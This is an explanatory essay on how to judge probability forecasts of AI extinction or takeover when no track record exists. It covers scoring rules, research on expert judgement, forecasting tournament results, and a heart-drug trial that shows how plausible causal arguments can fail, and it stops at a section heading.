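# How to judge forecasts of unprecedented AI outcomes when no track record exists

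## What a track record shows and what can replace it

People usually decide which forecasters to believe by looking at their track records, the past forecasts that someone has compared with what happened. But AI has not yet outperformed people at everything, and people have not permanently lost control of it, so anyone who gives a probability for either event has no past cases to point to. The alternative is to ask how a forecasting method produces its answer and why that process should lead to the truth.

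*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that urges governments not to act on such numbers, compares two hypothetical forecasters. Forecaster A puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 1%, and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A's figure is ten thousand times B's, so a government that believed A would put the problem near the top of its list, while one that believed B could reasonably leave it off.

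Real estimates also differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had done well on other forecasting questions, tried to change one another's minds. The essay reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

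### How scoring works, and where it stops

Much of the theory of scoring forecasts comes from weather forecasters, who learn the outcome the next day. Their track records can be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore pair calibration with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are on particular outcomes.

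A scoring rule combines both in one number. The best known goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were playing the verification system when they should have been studying the weather, and wanted a rule that gave them no reason to. In the form most people now use, the Brier score is

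B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Here are A and B on three invented yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's penalty | B's forecast | B's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
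| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | | 0.097 | | 0.22 |

B came closer on two questions out of three and still did worse, because squaring makes one confident miss expensive. (B may also have been unlucky. Events with a 20% chance do happen, and three questions are far too few to tell bad luck from bad judgement.)

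The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is also proper.

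Brier tried the rule on ten real rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than forecasting 30% every time, which scores 0.21. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice these because the original formula counts rain and no rain separately.) A track record can therefore show skill on those occasions, measured against a simple alternative. Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced exactly the same situations, since some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

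None of this settles the dispute about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, A's penalty on that question will be 0.0001 and B's practically zero, a difference too small to notice in any average. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. A's better record on other questions helps only if the skill carries over, and it might not. The essay gives the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Scores are also very bad at identifying people who overestimate tail risks, the risks of very unlikely events with very large consequences.

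### Why feedback matters to expertise

Someone who has spent twenty years on a subject may have good judgement even if no one has ever scored it. Psychologists have studied when experts develop such judgement, and their findings suggest that it depends mostly on the task the expert faces.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Studies of physicists and chess players had found real skill, while studies of clinical psychologists had found very little. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors perform well, but stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. *The Importance of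 the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found much the same pattern among weather forecasters, whose accuracy differed far more between tasks than between forecasters.

Shanteau listed the features associated with good and poor expert performance. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces the list and places AI prediction firmly on the poor side. The last column below applies each feature to forecasts of human-level AI and of AI takeover. "Stimuli" are what the expert examines, such as a cow or a patient.

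| Good performance | Poor performance | AI forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Poor: the systems change within months |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Poor: much depends on what companies, governments and AI systems do |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | Poor: experts read the same data differently |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Poor wherever progress needs new ideas |
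| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good for arrival dates, poor for takeover |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Poor: a first arrival happens once |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed: computing power is measurable, the amount that human-level AI needs is not |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Mixed: forecasters can split the question into parts |
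| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Poor: models exist, but none has a record on these outcomes |

The feedback row probably matters most. Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open. Predicted dates that passed without human-level AI gave some feedback, but each showed only that one forecast was too early, not which of the later forecasts were any good.

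Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts can move their approach towards the good column, above all by breaking the problem up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) does this for arguments about when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It splits the disagreement into three questions: whether more computing power and data will be enough, how fast capable systems would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Some of these questions have parts that can be measured. The paper still lists the lack of resolved forecasts, which are needed to check calibration, among the field's main weaknesses.

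Some AI questions do resolve, and one did so recently. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of an achievement whose date is very hard to predict because it needs insight and not just work. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts a related question. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and in November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of it. The 60% forecast therefore gets a Brier penalty of 0.16, which is respectable. The forecast looks worse on timing. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over fifteen years means about 6% in the first year. A single question can't establish that the panel was too slow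 in general, but forecasters can learn from a result like this, and forecasts of extinction will never produce one.

### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Shanteau's ten rows reduce to two conditions for expert intuition to work. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying cases where it works, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. The environment therefore has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

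Fire commanders meet both conditions. Buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, and a commander sees many fires. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet them too. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Picking stocks fails the first condition, because any publicly available cue would already be reflected in the price. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting fails it too, and they cite research in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The second condition also depends on the first, since, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

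AI takeover fails the second condition, because nobody has had any practice with it. It is harder to say whether it fails the first. There may be valid early signs of a loss of control, but no one has seen which signs come before one. AI researchers do have real skill in related work, where they find out fairly soon whether a training idea worked. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks but not others "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal among professionals. It is also a source of overconfidence, because feedback on short-term tasks makes people feel sure about long-term ones. Feeling sure is poor evidence of being right. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he kept feeling that he understood each one even after statistics had shown the assessments to be nearly worthless.

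A standard remedy is to replace the expert with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. But the requirements they list for such a formula include a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases, and we have neither for AI takeover.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

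Kahneman and Klein's test is useful because it gives a reason to trust or distrust a judgement, based on where it came from, before anyone knows whether it was right. Applying the test means judging a method by its mechanism, that is, by what ties its output to the truth. We can judge surveys, prediction markets and computer models in the same way as hunches.

A mechanistic argument is a narrower idea. It is one kind of method, which names some causes and works out their combined effect. Armstrong and colleagues call this a causal model and contrast it with extending a trend, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, without knowing what drives it. An argument can describe every cause in detail and still have a poor mechanism in the first sense, if the way its author built it would not have exposed a false step.

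Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact that would end civilisation, even though no one has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how frequency falls as size increases, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes this calculation and argues that AI has nothing comparable. Some authors estimate the computing power that human-level AI needs by assuming that it matches the human brain, but the essay calls such assumptions far more tenuous than the asteroid ones. They also don't address whether such an AI could be controlled.

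That objection is fair, but it applies most strongly to the last steps of a takeover argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the subject into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. Researchers can study the intermediate mechanisms without waiting for the outcome, and the steps that would make the damage permanent are the most uncertain. So there may be good evidence for parts of the argument even if there isn't for the whole.

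### Four questions for any method

The same four questions apply to each method, whether it gives A's answer or B's. An estimate of one in a million needs a justification, just as an estimate of 1% does.

1. What goes in? Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, far closer together than the human researchers. That looks like a consensus until one asks where the answers came from. The models had probably learned from text that included published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If so, they add little to the polls they echo.

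2. Why should the output track the truth? For asteroids the answer is physics plus a long series of observations. For a fire commander it is years of fires. "The forecasters are clever and thought hard" is a weaker answer, because cleverness is no help where there is little evidence to be clever about.

3. Would anyone notice an error? Sometimes the feedback itself misleads. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had a knack for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands in between, so the hunches came true. AI forecasts could go wrong in the opposite direction. If a warning leads to precautions and no disaster follows, both the people who believed the warning and the people who dismissed it will feel vindicated.

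4. How did the method do elsewhere, when the answers came late? This one is a check on the other three, because a process can look sound and still fail. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would work for two months on getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one such problem. They were as expert as anyone alive, some had built working computers, and they had divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the plan would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, and it was wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade, and was right. Anyone comparing the two on credentials and method would have backed Dartmouth.

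## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over

Credentials would have misled people in 1955, so a natural alternative is to judge forecasters by their accuracy scores. Nobody has a score on extinction, but the people who forecast it also forecast events that will be settled within a few years. Perhaps forecasters who get those right deserve more trust on the longer-term questions.

One purpose of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction, was to test whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Between June and October, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some covering the next two or three years and some running to 2100. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of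 Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### What the 2022 tournament found

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Among them were four about AI. Three asked how well language models would do on a benchmark: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

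| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both expected climate technology to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. So the superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

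Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, so they had some skill. But the typical participant in either group failed to beat two very simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat the formula that extends the trend.

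Extending trend lines has worked well in AI before. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that a 1995 textbook correctly predicted that a chess program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 by extending the trend in the best programs' ratings since 1965. But neither trend extrapolation nor the no-change formula is useful for forecasting extinction. There is no series of partial extinctions to extrapolate from, and the no-change formula gives every catastrophe a 0% chance, so it scores perfectly each year until a catastrophe happens.

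The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill and beliefs about risk may be unrelated, or 38 questions may measure skill too crudely to reveal a link.

The four AI questions can settle only a little. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, so someone who missed one was likely to miss the others. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1. I think the right figure is somewhere in between, but it is evidence only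 about the pace of AI over three years, and an expert who foresaw the gold medal could still be quite wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

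Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a larger survey with a shorter horizon, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The sample wasn't neutral, since half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

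| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
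| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, but the forecasts about the wider world were worse. Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

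Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions prove little, but the pattern is a reason for caution about forecasts of a takeover. Forecasters did best where they could extend a clean series of numbers, which is much harder to do for a takeover than for revenue.

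Respondents who expected all-capable machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch suggests this is unsurprising because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, while Ege Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch thinks much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track real progress. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would do little to show which of them is right.

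Later results mostly show that people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were generally the only group that was too optimistic, and the error was small. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario and found that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% after more data came in. These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. They bear on takeover only by suggesting that the question may come up sooner.

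Some people skip the scoring and ask whose general outlook has better fit events. The discussion under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) shows how badly this works. Commenters revisited an old AI debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson had expected software that could use CYC, a hand-built store of common-sense facts, well before software that could use ordinary human writing, but language models proved him wrong. Yudkowsky had taken seriously the idea that a handful of people could build an AI that quickly took over the world, but the leading projects have since become billion-dollar efforts. Each side could therefore claim a win. One commenter pointed out that explaining afterwards why your outlook fits isn't much harder than defending it in the first place.

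### Forecasts over decades

Three years is short compared with the wait until 2100, and evidence about forecasts of ten years or more is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser looked for it in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found little he could learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. People also rarely recorded what a simple method would have predicted, so a correct forecast may just have been an easy one. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the best-known studies had later checked whether the forecasts were right.

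He hoped for more from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who had collected 25-year forecasts that would come due by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives their average Brier scores. The "base rate" row shows the score a forecaster would have received by giving every case the actual frequency of the outcome, which nobody could have known at the time.

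| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Some people can forecast 25 years ahead. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage. Short-range skill was associated with long-range skill on nuclear weapons, where the specialists knew something useful about which governments wanted a bomb and could build one.

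That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. There were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and every success concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The 1997 group answered one question that resembles extinction more closely: how likely was it that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat?

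| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better record over the first 25 years. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so that record doesn't help anyone choose between their longer-term forecasts.

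Luck may also explain part of the record. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, and the specialists scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of going 25 years without one, so we can't tell from a single run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% or vastly smaller.

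### Why scores miss exaggerated small risks

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G.

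The Brier figure is the easier one to follow. Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, G's expected penalty is larger than F's by (ε − p)². Only one question in a hundred is like that, so the average gap over all questions is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Luck moves the scores far more than this. The variance of a single score is roughly 0.1, so an average over N questions typically strays by about √(0.1/N), and that falls to the size of the gap only when N is around a trillion. With the logarithmic score the gap is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, which is why fewer questions are enough. (These are rough figures. A fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.)

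Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and the luck in those scores would cancel out. The number of questions needed would then drop to roughly 100,000 under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of such questions would need about 1,000.

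Larger exaggerations would show up even sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If the 1% were right, about three should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. This kind of error can therefore be detected. But nobody can ask 300 separate questions about human extinction. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of dam failures may not exaggerate the risk from AI, so the test again depends on whether the habit carries over between subjects.

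AI forecasting systems can answer questions in these quantities, and they have become good at ordinary ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open problem how much the systems' accuracy falls on less ordinary questions. Even a system with a hundred thousand resolved forecasts, a far better record than any person's, would have no record on extinction.

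Scoring rules differ greatly in how they penalise forecasts that are too low. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that score for catastrophes because it makes forecasters afraid of missing one. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that it pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the report with the best expected score is the average, about 1%, which is also the probability the forecaster ought to hold. However, a reader who sees only "1%" can't tell that the forecaster was unsure whether the risk was 2% or practically zero.

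### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The thought experiment is part of a wider argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which recognises three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is induction from past cases, which is how insurers estimate the risk of car accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The second is deduction from a reliable model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out the thief's plan, but nobody understands the future of AI that well. That leaves personal judgement backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their numbers and found mostly speculation, with no quantitative models of how things would go wrong.

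They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 3%" isn't one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. They don't object to forecasts of milestones, where forecasters can demonstrate skill.

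They wrote that anyone who does rely on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts had done worse in past research. The tournament's results, which came out later, weaken that advice, because the experts were as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate on AI.

Defenders of stated probabilities reply that people who refuse to give a number are still forecasting, but more vaguely. "Negligible" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a billion to another. Numbers also show when opinion is changing. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying flatly that Russia would invade and others that it would not.

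That example resolved within weeks, so it can't show that a forecast of extinction deserves belief. But forecasters who put a number on extinction can still commit themselves to something checkable. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled attack shut down a country's power grid for a day. They must then give the attack at most a one in a thousand chance, because anything higher would imply an extinction risk above one in a million. If such an attack happens, their forecast was visibly bad. If they had only called the risk "negligible", they could have kept their view without admitting a mistake.

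Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. As a reader points out in a comment under the essay, if nobody can forecast the risk reliably, nobody can be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a political principle, not a finding about forecasts, and it is a stronger argument against a ban than against a precaution that restricts people very little.

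They would prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which requires someone to state the range. A precaution that is justified at the superforecasters' 0.38% is also justified at the experts' 3%, so a government can adopt it without deciding which group to believe. The choice between the groups matters only for measures that are justified at 3% but not at 0.38%, and short-term scores help least with those measures.

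## How often plausible causal arguments prove right: evidence from medicine

When a government can't use scores to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%, it has to examine the reasoning behind the numbers. Much of that reasoning consists of causal arguments about whether AI will escape human control. Medicine gives a rough idea of how often convincing causal arguments turn out to be right, because doctors have made a great many of them and trials have later tested them.

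A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Doctors knew from earlier studies that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that they could infer from this that radiotherapy should help these patients breathe, because a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers still ran a trial, which found that radiotherapy did improve patients' breathing.

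Anyone who argues like this identifies the parts (the gland, the windpipe, the radiation), establishes how each acts on the next, and infers what will happen if someone changes one of them. A trend can't support that last step, because it only describes what happens while the causes stay as they are. Records of untreated patients might show how quickly breathing gets worse as a goitre grows, and extending that trend would give a decent forecast for the next untreated patient, but not for the first patient whose goitre a doctor shrinks.

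Causal arguments can apply to cases that nobody has observed, so they appeal to people forecasting an AI takeover. Such an argument works only if the parts of the mechanism behave in the new case as they did in the old ones, and if the argument leaves out no part that matters.

### The extra heartbeats

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which one of the heart's main chambers contracts before it has had time to fill. By the 1980s many cardiologists accepted the following argument for treating them:

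1. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a state of electrical chaos that soon kills the patient unless someone shocks the heart back into rhythm.
3. Certain drugs suppress extra beats.
4. Therefore these drugs will prevent sudden deaths.

Evidence supported the first three steps, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs because they suppressed the beats. Doctors prescribed them widely, although nobody had shown directly that they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. Some ethicists questioned whether it was acceptable to give half the patients a placebo.

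The trial's first results appeared in *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. They first tried the drugs on all 2,309 patients, using a portable heart monitor to see whether any of the three drugs under study suppressed the extra beats. One did in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo in the main part of the trial. The drugs had therefore already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, so the main part tested only the last step of the argument.

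Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, gave these results after an average of ten months:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death from arrhythmia, or a cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Some later accounts give the 4.5% and 1.2% as death rates, but those figures include people who survived. Deaths from any cause are the better measure. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, and in the final count, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

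A simple sum shows where the argument failed:

effect on deaths = effect through extra beats + effect through everything else the drug does

The cardiologists had estimated the first term and, in effect, assumed the second was zero. The trial measured the total, a death rate 4.7 percentage points higher. Suppressing the beats may have saved some lives, but if so, the drugs caused more deaths in some other way. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scar tissue and to heart muscle that was still short of blood.

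Howick thinks partial knowledge made things worse. Doctors understood some of the steps, which made the treatment look respectable, so they prescribed more of it. Howick cites an estimate that such drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

### Why doctors believed it

Holman (2019), in *Philosophers on drugs*, thinks this is the wrong moral and blames commercial interests instead of causal reasoning. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, describes the role of those interests. Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory, had said that only a minority of patients needed treatment, but the drug companies wanted a much bigger market. The FDA and the companies held a conference to decide what would count as evidence that a drug worked. The expert who led it had company funding and prevented discussion of objections.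 The conference accepted suppression of extra beats as evidence, which was far cheaper to measure than deaths. The companies then published the same study several times, funded sympathetic researchers and paid them to teach other doctors.

Holman also reports that in the twelve months after the trial, sales of Mexitil, a related drug that CAST had not tested, rose by 45%. If doctors had been relying on the causal argument, its failure should have put them off the related drugs too.

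Marketing is a good explanation of why so many doctors believed the argument, but it doesn't explain why the argument was wrong. In one respect Holman's account makes causal arguments look even less reliable, because Holman denies that the evidence was flimsy. Researchers had found that extra heartbeats predicted death even after adjusting for how badly the heart was damaged. Some patients had died while wearing a heart monitor, and the recordings showed an extra beat setting off the fatal rhythm. The conclusion was therefore false even though there was decent evidence for the individual steps.

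However, critics could point to some early studies which had found that the drugs could themselves cause dangerous rhythms in roughly one patient in nine, a harm the argument left out. The companies had no reason to advertise this. Readers of an AI forecast can likewise ask who profits when people repeat its argument and whether the argument's critics get the same audience.

### How often drug arguments succeed

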